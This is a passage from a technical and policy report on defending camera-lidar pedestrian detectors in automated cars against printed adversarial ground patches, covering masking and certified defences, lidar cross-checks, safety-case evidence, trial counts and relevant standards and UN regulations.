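| BEVFusion-PKU, Grace-BEV | 0.681 and 0.692 | 0.573 and 0.657 | 1.2 million |
| BEVFusion, Post Fusion Stabilizer | 0.692 and 0.695 | 0.626 and 0.638 | 3.3 million |

Both additions are fast enough for a car. Grace-BEV adds 0.05 milliseconds per frame to BEVFusion-MIT, and the stabilizer adds about 6 milliseconds to BEVFusion's 71. The stabilizer also helps with damaged images, raising mAP from 0.588 to 0.632 in severe darkness. On 200 frames recorded with the researchers' vehicle, it raised mAP from 0.329 to 0.353 by day and from 0.241 to 0.292 at night.

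Neither group tested adversarial input, and there are reasons to doubt that these methods would stop a ground patch. Grace-BEV mixes its two sets of image features according to lidar statistics alone. A flat patch hardly changes those statistics, and it affects both sets of features. A later gate can weaken individual camera or lidar features, but the researchers trained it with blank images, not deceptive ones.

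The stabilizer estimates how reliable each grid cell is. Dong and colleagues trained this estimate on the share of laser points that remain in a cell after a simulated lidar fault. A printed sheet removes no points from nearby cells, so by that standard those cells are fully reliable. The stabilizer's other parts might still correct some of the damage, but measuring how much would require an attack on the complete system.

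Despite its name, *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) deals with missing sensor data. Its module predicts missing camera or lidar features from the six previous frames. When each sensor's data had a 30% chance of being absent, the module raised BEVFusion's mAP from 0.433 to 0.506. But it replaces features only when a sensor's data is absent. A camera that photographs a ground patch is working normally, so the detector would use the misleading features unchanged. If the car has been waiting in front of the patch, the earlier frames that the module predicts from also contain the pattern.

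### Finding and masking the patch

Software can search the camera image for a patch and cover it before the detector runs. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists several such methods. Local Gradients Smoothing (2019) looks for areas with unusually abrupt changes in brightness and tones them down. Segment and Complete (2022) trains a separate network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, fills gaps in the marked shape, and removes the whole area from the image.

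Masking suits fusion models because they usually perform better with a blank area than with a misleading one, but finding the patch is harder than masking it. The penalty that Yan and colleagues used to make patterns printable also reduces abrupt changes in the pattern, which would help it evade a filter that looks for such changes. The posters in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* resemble ordinary asphalt. An attacker could also optimise a ground patch to deceive both the detector and the masking network.

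Segment and Complete tests its defence against attackers who know about it, but only with camera-based detectors. Real roads would also cause false alarms, because zebra crossings, arrows and painted advertisements are flat printed patterns, like adversarial patches. Blanking out a crossing may do little harm, but blanking out someone's patterned coat removes the camera's evidence of that person and leaves the detection to the lidar.

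### Guarantees from masking

Certified defences don't need to find the patch. They come with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can change a particular result, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

ObjectSeeker, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, is a defence for camera-based detectors. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blanked out. It runs the detector on all the copies and adds objects that the detector did not find in the complete image.

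If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, one of the copies contains none of it, so the patch cannot affect the detector's output for that copy. A person is certified if, for every permitted position of the patch, the detector still produces a box that covers enough of the person in at least one copy without the patch.

This method is well suited to ground patches. With the example camera from the earlier calculations, the far edge of a sheet centred 7 metres ahead is 182 pixels below the horizon. The feet of a person 10 metres away are 150 pixels below it, so a horizontal line can separate the person from the sheet. If the software blanks out everything below the sheet's far edge, someone standing in the middle of the sheet would lose only the lowest 32 of about 243 pixels of their height. A patch on the person's chest is much harder to remove without hiding most of the person.

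The guarantee holds only for the number and size of patches assumed in the proof, although the masks don't have to match the patch. In a camera image of 1600 by 900 pixels, the example sheet covers about 1.6% of the area, and the 3-by-5-metre sheet at the same distance covers about 6%, so a proof for patches of up to 1% would apply to neither. Certification also uses labelled test images, in which researchers know where the people are. Without those labels on the road, the software can't tell whether the proof covers the person ahead.

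The same reasoning should extend to a camera-lidar model when the patch doesn't change the lidar data, but running the model on every masked copy is slow. Ten lines in each direction produce 40 copies. At the 71 milliseconds per frame that Dong and colleagues measured for BEVFusion, processing the copies and the original one after another would take 2.9 seconds. Computing the lidar features only once would save some of that time. More copies also raise the chance of a false detection.

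### Guarantees from random samples

MMCert (2024) is designed for models that use several kinds of data. It randomly selects a small part of each input, such as some of the pixels and some of the laser points, and runs the model on the selection. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote of the model's outputs. An attacker who has changed a few pixels or points can influence only the selections that contain at least one of them.

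The principle can be shown with a simplified version in which only the image changes. If the attacker alters r of n pixels and each selection contains k pixels, the probability that a selection contains no altered pixel is

q = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) ≈ (1 − r/n)^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from n. The attacker can change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. If the leading answer has a share p₁ of the votes and the next one has p₂, the leader is therefore certain to win whenever

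p₁ − p₂ > 2·(1 − q).

For the example sheet, r is 23,000 and n is 1.44 million. Even if the vote is unanimous, q must be above one half, which limits k to 43 pixels. No camera model can recognise a pedestrian from 43 scattered pixels, so almost all the evidence would have to come from the lidar.

MMCert's advantage is that it can also cover a limited number of changed laser points. Its developers tested it on finding the road surface in driving data and on recognising emotions from video and sound, not on detecting pedestrians. For a large printed patch that affects only the camera, leaving the camera out gives a simpler guarantee.

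### A lidar-only detector as a cross-check

If a ground patch reflects the laser much as the road does, it can't mislead a detector that uses only lidar, however large the patch is and however much the attacker knows about the network.

Cheng and colleagues compiled published mAP figures for five designs, each trained once with lidar alone and once with both sensors.

| Design | mAP with lidar only | mAP with both sensors | Difference |
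|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.088 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.045 |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.034 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.007 |

Replacing BEVFusion-PKU with its lidar-only version would lower mAP by 0.030, or about 4%. mAP averages over ten object classes on nuScenes, so this seemingly small loss may be concentrated in classes such as bicycles, which the early lidar detector tested by Caesar and colleagues hardly ever found. The figures also don't measure how many distant pedestrians only the fused version detects.

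A car can keep the fused detector, with its mAP of 0.679, and run a lidar-only detector beside it. The software compares the two lists of detections and treats a person who appears only on the lidar list as a possible hazard. The second network can be small. CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, has 6 million parameters, compared with 41 million for BEVFusion-MIT. Zhang and colleagues measured CenterPoint's mAP at 0.563.

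In Grace-BEV, the BEVFusion-PKU version reached an mAP of 0.657 without cameras, about the same as the 0.649 of the version trained on lidar alone. Developers could therefore also run one network twice, first with the camera images and then with blank ones, and compare the results. The second run would be as independent of printed patterns as a separate lidar detector. But both runs would share weights, so a fault in the lidar part of the network would affect both.

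### Which sensor to trust

The usual objection is the one that Cheng and colleagues leave open: a disagreement doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong.

To choose a safe speed, though, the car doesn't have to settle that question. Suppose p is the probability that the person on the lidar list is real, H is the harm of hitting them, and F is the harm of stopping for nothing. Stopping is the better choice if

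p·H > (1 − p)·F, or p > F/(F + H).

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that a person is in its path is above about 0.1%. Stopping can therefore be justified even when the lidar detector is probably wrong.

The main drawback is therefore the number of false stops. Suppose the lidar detector reports a lasting false pedestrian in the car's path once every 10 kilometres. A car averaging 20 km/h would stop for nothing twice an hour, and a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make 20,000 false stops a day. Some could cause rear-end collisions, and an operator would soon be under pressure to weaken the rule or switch it off.

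Waiting for three consecutive reports would filter out brief errors, but not a bush that looks like a person from every angle. With ten frames a second, a car moving at 30 km/h would travel another 2.5 metres during the wait.

A better approach is to match the response to the situation. A moving car could first slow down and brake hard only if the disagreement continues or the person is close. A stationary car could wait. Waiting does very little harm when a car is about to set off from a crossing, which is also when a ground patch has the most time to work. The car still needs a way out if the lidar keeps detecting someone who isn't there, such as a request to a remote operator. If it drives on automatically after ten seconds, a patch that stays on the road can still be hiding a pedestrian from the camera when the car moves.

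The software needs a different rule when only the camera detects an object. If the car stopped every time this happened, anyone could stop it with a poster that produces false vehicle detections. At 10 metres, a real vehicle should return many laser points, so the software can usually dismiss a camera detection if the lidar finds nothing above the road surface there. At 60 metres, a real pedestrian may return only a few points, so a missing lidar detection is much weaker evidence that nothing is there. An attacker who can erase laser points, as in the simulation by Yoshida and colleagues, could exploit this rule to make the software dismiss a real object.

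Developers can therefore choose sensible rules without always knowing which sensor is right, but they need measured rates of false stops to set them. Published mAP figures aren't enough, because they don't measure how often a lidar-only detector would stop a car on an ordinary drive. Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that check for consistency between sensors as one of the main gaps in their field.

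### When the attack reaches both sensors

Comparing sensors can't reveal an attack that misleads all of them in the same way. In *Poster*, a conference summary of their MSF-ADV study, Cao, Wang and colleagues describe how well existing defences worked against the attack's 3D-printed objects. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in at least 91% of cases against the fusion methods in Apollo and Autoware.AI, and a simulated car running Apollo hit the object in all 100 runs.

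The researchers tried six existing defences for neural networks. Of those that didn't harm normal detection, the most effective still let the attack succeed 66% of the time. They don't name the six in the summary or say whether they recomputed the object for each defence. If they didn't recompute it, an attacker who knew about the defence might do better than 66%.

Cao and colleagues also considered adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions. They expect this to make an adversarial object harder, but not impossible, to design. Zhu and colleagues' tests support that view, since their boards misled radar as well as the camera and lidar.

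## What safety assurance would need to cover

A manufacturer that has added a lidar check or retrained its detector still has to convince others that the car is safe enough. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), the evidence has to come from safety analysis, testing and the way the company manages safety. The argument then has to explain why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim.

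Technical standards and vehicle regulations influence which hazards the argument covers. A ground patch doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

### A hazard between three standards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but perform too poorly in some situations, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attacks on a vehicle's electronics.

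ISO 26262 doesn't cover a ground patch that hides a pedestrian, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. The network's sensitivity to patterns on the road is a performance limitation, which fits ISO 21448, but that standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and someone placed the patch deliberately. ISO/SAE 21434 covers malicious acts, but it concentrates on attackers who interfere with electronic systems, and this attacker doesn't tamper with any. Three teams could each apply one of these standards correctly without any of them testing a ground patch.

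An engineer could still treat the patch as an ordinary performance problem, but that kind of analysis focuses on situations that cars are likely to meet. Ranked by natural frequency, ground patches would fall near the bottom of the list, because a computed pattern almost never arises by chance and random patterns of the same size did little harm in the experiments that included them.

Three newer documents leave more room for the hazard.

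| Document | Subject | How a ground patch could fit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | As an error in the output of a trained network |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | As a hazard that the safety case has to address |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and testing of automated driving systems | As a point where safety and cyber security overlap |

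All six documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires a manufacturer to follow them. None sets a limit on how often a printed pattern may hide a pedestrian.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 makes cyber security a legal condition for type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before sale. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

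*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) can be read as either excluding or covering adversarial patches on the road. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components", and a sheet of paper on the road does nothing to a component. But it defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual, which clearly includes a ground patch.

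An annex lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, together with countermeasures. None of the entries describes altered surroundings, but three come close.

| Threat in the annex | Listed countermeasure | Use against a ground patch |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker needs no remote access |
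| Manipulating what a sensor measures, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Preventing and detecting unauthorised access | None, because anyone can walk onto a public road |
| Falsifying driving data such as speed or mileage | Access control, with a suggestion to compare data from different sources | The comparison could help if one source is a lidar-only detector |

The list is a minimum. A manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another countermeasure where the listed ones aren't sufficient. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has identified a risk but hasn't protected the vehicle against it. A manufacturer must therefore deal with ground patches if it includes them in its assessment, but if it leaves them out, it can argue that they aren't a cyber risk.

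The authority could challenge that argument. Under the regulation, its staff should understand automotive risk assessment, such as that in ISO 26262, the earlier edition of ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. An examiner who knows all three standards is well placed to notice a hazard that none of them covers.

### Rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the countries voted under two agreements. The first, from 1958, allows a car approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China voted under the second, from 1998, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

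After the vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July 2026 giving the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. UN Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, as outside the regulation's scope, so the lane-centering system that Sato and colleagues attacked would not be covered.

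According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in service. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, lists six areas of the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and none is specific to attacks. How thoroughly a manufacturer has to examine ground patches will therefore depend largely on what it puts into the safety case and what the authority asks about.

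The authority would have one strong argument, because the rules require safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver, waiting 7 metres from people on a crossing in daylight, would not overlook them because of a patterned sheet on the asphalt. A vulnerable car fails this standard if it applies to each situation, but a rare attack would barely affect the result if the standard applies to an average over all driving. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, without presuming that any one approach is better.

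Incident reporting raises a similar problem. An earlier draft of the guidance asked manufacturers to report when an attacker had compromised a safety-relevant electronic control unit. Another proposal with the same title, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would extend this to any identified cyber security threat to such a unit. A ground patch does not compromise a control unit, so the earlier wording would not cover it. The broader wording would cover it only if a misleading image counts as a threat to the computer that processes it.

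The details may still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft intended for a UN session in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the task force for Regulation 155 put a review of the cyber security requirements in the automated driving rules on its September agenda.

The EU's binding type-approval rules for automated driving systems, in the March 2026 version on EUR-Lex, call for documents demonstrating that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios". This leaves open whether a deliberately altered road is a relevant scenario. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, requiring measures against inputs designed to make a model err. However, most of the Act's duties, including this one, don't apply directly to vehicles under type approval. The European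 Commission only has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving cars. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, sets out draft safety principles for deciding whether to grant it. The consultation proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver and leaves cyber security to other parts of the legal framework. As a result, one set of rules could cover a car's failure to detect a pedestrian because of a ground patch, while another covers the person who laid the patch.

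In the US, the vote for the global rules doesn't by itself bind manufacturers. NHTSA explains that each country follows its own procedure to adopt all or part of the text, or gives notice that it can't. Separately, NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing federal vehicle standards apply to new designs such as cars with automated driving. Its purpose was to find obstacles to showing conformity with those standards, not to set a test for adversarial patches.

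### Testing the redundancy argument

A manufacturer's argument that a car with two kinds of sensor will almost never miss a pedestrian would depend on an assumption, which a short calculation with invented numbers can show. Here, an encounter is one occasion when a car has to avoid a pedestrian.

Suppose a camera detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of 100 encounters and a lidar detector in 1 of 1,000. If the misses are independent and the car stops when either detector reports someone, it fails only when both miss:

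1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000.

Now suppose the car uses a feature-level fusion network that has the same low miss rate in ordinary traffic. A ground patch is present in 1 of 10,000 encounters and hides the pedestrian from this network in 70% of them:

1/10,000 × 0.7 = 7/100,000.

The patch alone causes seven times the total number of misses calculated for the two sensors. Better sensors would hardly reduce the overall number of misses. If the camera detector missed only 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the ordinary misses would fall from 1 to 0.1 per 100,000 encounters, but the 7 caused by the patch would remain.

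Independence can also fail without an attacker. Suppose 1 in 1,000 encounters happens in dense fog, where the camera detector misses half the pedestrians and the lidar detector misses a fifth. The overall miss rates can still be 1 in 100 for the camera and 1 in 1,000 for the lidar, but the two detectors tend to fail in the same encounters.

| Cause of the miss | Calculation | Misses per 100,000 encounters |
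|---|---|---|
| Both detectors miss independently | 1/100 × 1/1,000 | 1 |
| Both detectors miss in fog | 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 | 10 |
| Patch hides the pedestrian from the fused network | 1/10,000 × 0.7 | 7 |
| Patch hides the pedestrian, and a separate lidar detector also misses | 1/10,000 × 0.7 × 1/1,000 | 0.007 |

The last row shows that a separate lidar detector that can stop the car could reduce the misses from the patch by a factor of 1,000. This assumes that the patch doesn't affect the lidar detector and that the detector is no worse than usual where attackers lay patches. However, an attacker could choose a crossing where a parked van blocks most of the laser points. The safety case therefore needs a measurement of how often the lidar detector misses pedestrians that the fused network has already missed, rather than its average miss rate over all encounters.

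### Why nobody can measure the attacker's frequency in advance

The least reliable number in this calculation is the 1 in 10,000. For a component fault, engineers can estimate such a figure from tests. If 1,000 lidars run for 1,000 hours each and five fail, the failure rate is about one in 200,000 hours. Other lidars of the same design should fail at a similar rate under the same conditions, and nobody adapts the faults to get around the engineers' fixes.

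Attackers respond to defenses. If a manufacturer protects its cars against sheets on the road, an attacker can switch to posters on a wall or look for a rival's car that is easier to fool. Once someone publishes a pattern that works, other people can print it the same day. A pattern that fools one car may also fool every car running the same software, whereas lidars fail one at a time.

Because of this clustering, a fleet-wide average greatly understates the risk to people walking near a patch. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters with pedestrians a day, and someone lays a patch at a busy crossing where 100 of those encounters take place. The patch is present in only 1 of every 10,000 encounters, but at a success rate of 70%, the cars would miss about 70 pedestrians that day, all at that crossing.

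A long safe record isn't enough evidence either. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. If none of the cars met a ground patch on those miles, this would statistically support a rate below one patch per 19 million miles, but only if attackers kept behaving the same way. The crash statistics also don't show whether anyone looked for patches.

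Security engineers usually deal with this by judging how feasible an attack is instead of predicting how often it will happen. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they can base that judgment on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Most of these requirements are low for the ground patch that Cheng and colleagues tested. The main obstacle is that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model.

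For the central claim of its safety case, the manufacturer can therefore show how the car behaves when a patch is present, without estimating how many patches there will be. The authority can then combine this result with several assumptions about attackers, including pessimistic ones.

### The claims and their evidence

A suitable main claim might be that when a flat printed sheet within the stated limits lies on the road, the car does not drive into a pedestrian whom its lidar can measure. Seven narrower claims would have to support this claim.

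| Claim | Evidence | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed attacker and patch are realistic | Limits on size, number, position and knowledge, each with a reason | Limits chosen to match what the defence can handle |
| The result holds on a real road | Tests in which camera and lidar record the same people and sheet, with the car waiting, setting off and approaching | Photographs paired with older lidar data |
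| The car withstands an attacker who knows its defences | New patterns computed for the complete system | Patterns made for a different model |
| Each person is safe | The longest gap in detection for every pedestrian, and the outcome of every encounter | A small average fall in AP |
| The fallback prevents a collision | Stopping distances and the rate of false stops in normal traffic | A diagram showing two sensors |
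| The operator would notice an attack | Stored sensor data and exercises with planted sheets | A log of the objects the car detected |
| The claims remain true after a software update | Repeated attacks on the new version | Results for the old version |

No test can support a claim about every possible patch, so the safety case has to state which patches and attackers it covers. For example, it might cover up to two flat sheets, each at most 3 by 5 metres, anywhere on the road within 25 metres of the car, made by someone who has the network's weights but can't touch the car. The safety case also has to justify each limit. It could reasonably exclude a sheet of 500 square metres because people would notice someone laying it, but it would be less reasonable to assume that no outsider will ever obtain the weights, since thousands of cars may carry a copy.

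The manufacturer should also test a few patches just outside the limits. If the car detects pedestrians when the patch is 15 square metres but misses every one at 16, the safety case depends heavily on attackers staying within an arbitrary limit.

The tests for a safety case need a moving car with its full set of sensors, and dummies in place of people. They also need control runs with a plain sheet that lacks the adversarial pattern, and with no sheet. If the car reacts late in those runs too, the problem is ordinary pedestrian detection rather than the pattern.

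Safety tests need **adaptive attacks** that target everything that could stop the car, including the tracker and any separate lidar detector. The attacks also have to work at the distances where the car must start braking, as the stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues showed. Separate runs of the optimisation may produce patterns of very different strength, so testers should compute many patterns, report how much effort they spent and include the strongest in the track tests.

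A safety case needs to report both the share of pedestrians detected and the number of encounters in which the car missed someone. Suppose five people cross together in each of 20 encounters. If the car misses one person in every group, it detects 80% of the pedestrians, but all 20 encounters could end in a collision. If it instead misses all five people in four encounters, it still detects 80%, but only those four encounters could end in a collision. The safety case also needs to report how long each miss lasted and whether the car still stopped in time.

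### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty. If a car misses the pedestrian with probability p in each trial, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n for large n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 trials and no misses, the manufacturer can claim a miss rate below 0.1%, because a true rate of 0.1% would produce no misses only about 5% of the time. The last column below is based on five minutes per trial, including repositioning the dummy and the car.

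| Trials without a miss | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence | Time on the test track |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Below 18% | About 1 hour |
| 300 | Below 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | Below 0.001% | 25,000 hours |

With one miss, the manufacturer could still support a miss rate below 0.1%, but it would need more trials, about 4,750 in total.

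A claim about how the car behaves when a patch is present is more practical to test than a claim about its overall miss rate. Showing that a car misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials. But if patches are present in 1 of 10,000 encounters and the car misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians when one is present, patches contribute at most 0.01 misses per 100,000 encounters. Even if patches were a hundred times as common as assumed, they would contribute at most 1 miss per 100,000.

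The rule requires independent trials, but successive frames from a waiting car show nearly the same scene. So 3,000 frames from 15 waits of 20 seconds each count as little more than 15 trials, and support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 18%. The 245 test frames from one junction in the main ground-patch experiment are closer to a single trial than to 245.

The result also applies only to the tested conditions, in the proportions tested. If a manufacturer runs 300 trials in each of ten conditions, such as dry daylight, rain and darkness, 3,000 perfect results support a claim of 0.1% for the mixture but only 1% for rain alone. An attacker can wait for rain, so the condition that the manufacturer considers most dangerous should get enough trials to support its own claim.

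The choice of patterns creates a harder problem. Suppose the testers compute 20 patterns, use each in 150 trials, and the system misses no pedestrians. This result supports a miss rate below 0.1% for a random choice among these 20 patterns, but only below 2% for any one of them. It supports no figure for a stronger pattern that the testers failed to find, and more trials of the same 20 would not change that. The effort behind the adaptive attack is therefore as important in the safety case as the number of trials.

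### Fallback, monitoring and updates

Tests of the fallback have to last as long as a real attack could. A 20-second test would miss a rule that lets a waiting car drive on after a minute.

A remote operator could resolve many disagreements between the fused network and the lidar detector, because a pattern computed to fool a neural network doesn't stop a person from recognising a pedestrian on a screen. The operator would need the original camera image, since a display showing only detected objects would omit any pedestrian the network missed.

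A successful attack is hard to monitor for because it leaves few signs, and a log of detected objects has no entry for a person the software missed. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the UN rules require cars to record safety-relevant data. For ground patches, the most useful trigger for saving images and laser points would be a disagreement between the lidar detector and the fused network. If the car saved data only after a collision, the operator would have no record of the near misses that came before it.

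HORIBA MIRA assumes two safety case reports, one from the manufacturer on the vehicle and one from the operator on its deployment. This division suits the problem well because the manufacturer can test the detector, while the operator knows which crossings its cars use every day and can send someone to remove a suspicious sheet.

The two also need a plan for when someone publishes a working pattern. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report on their monitoring at least once a year, or more often if relevant, and to confirm that their countermeasures still work. A yearly report is too slow for a pattern that might fool a whole fleet, so the safety case should state who can restrict the cars' routes or speed, and how quickly.

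Software updates are another difficulty because test results for the old network don't support a claim about the new one. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cyber security performance, and the authority can demand further tests. Whether a retrained pedestrian detector counts as such a change depends on whether a ground patch is a cyber threat, which is unsettled.

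Some proposals would reduce outside checks on updates. A Dutch paper submitted for an October 2026 UN session proposes regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes, including how it controls changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid specific test procedures for AI products and the need to reapprove a vehicle after each model update. Such a system can work for ground patches only if the manufacturer's process includes a new attack on every new model.

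Generating new attack patterns takes little enough computing time to be included in safety assurance. Cheng and colleagues needed three hours per pattern, so 20 new patterns would take about 60 hours on one graphics processor, or three hours on 20 of them. A manufacturer could run these attacks on recorded data before each release and repeat a sample on the track. If the new model did noticeably worse on the recordings, the manufacturer would have to repeat the full set of track tests.

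### How much priority patches deserve

Time on a test track is limited, so testing ground patches leaves engineers less time to test for rain, darkness or children stepping out from behind parked cars. There are good arguments for putting these ordinary hazards first.

Missed pedestrians already occur without any attacker. Gupta and Passerone describe detecting pedestrians and cyclists as a significant remaining challenge, citing results on the KITTI dataset. They also mention the self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that were reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024. We can't tell from that count how many crashes the vehicles caused, but it includes many real cases to learn from, while there appear to be no such cases for ground patches on public roads.

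Regulators may not yet test ordinary pedestrian detection thoroughly enough. The European Transport Safety Council criticised a draft of the EU's rules because its tests focused mainly on other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. Anyone who accepts that criticism could reasonably want better basic tests before special tests for printed patterns.

The evidence on ground patches is also limited, since it comes from one research group and two vulnerable models. In the hypothetical calculation, fog caused more misses than the patch did. If patches were present in only one in a million encounters, they would cause 0.07 misses per 100,000 encounters, and fog would cause more than a hundred times as many.

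Supporters of a separate requirement can accept all of this and still object to ranking hazards by their past frequency. Making the first copy of an adversarial patch takes expertise, but anyone with a printer can make more. Unlike fog, a patch might therefore become a hundred times as common after someone uploads a file, and the manufacturer would have no time to develop a defence once that happened.

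Good results in ordinary traffic make this argument stronger. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's claim of 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. A fleet could achieve such a figure and still be vulnerable to a pattern it has never encountered. As ordinary crashes become rarer, a successful attack would account for a larger share of the remaining crashes.

Regulation 155 sets a precedent by requiring manufacturers to consider listed threats, such as tampered software updates, whether or not anyone has attacked that particular model. A requirement covering ground patches would apply the same principle to an attack that reaches the car through its cameras. Without one, manufacturers have less reason to pay for the tests. Khan and colleagues also find that research so far is biased towards short-term evaluation, which is unlikely to change by itself.

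The two positions disagree more about what to test than about what to build. A separate lidar detector that can stop the car would also help when the camera detector fails for ordinary reasons, such as low sun. Testing with adaptive attacks, however, helps mainly against attackers, and it is the work most likely to be neglected if ordinary failures always come first.

A sensible compromise would be to require every manufacturer whose cars merge camera and lidar features in one network to attack each new version on recorded data, which is cheap. The expensive track tests could depend on the car's design. If the car has a lidar detector that can stop it and that printed colours can't influence, a few hundred trials may be enough to confirm that the detector works. If only the fused network can detect a pedestrian, the manufacturer should have to run the full 3,000 trials.
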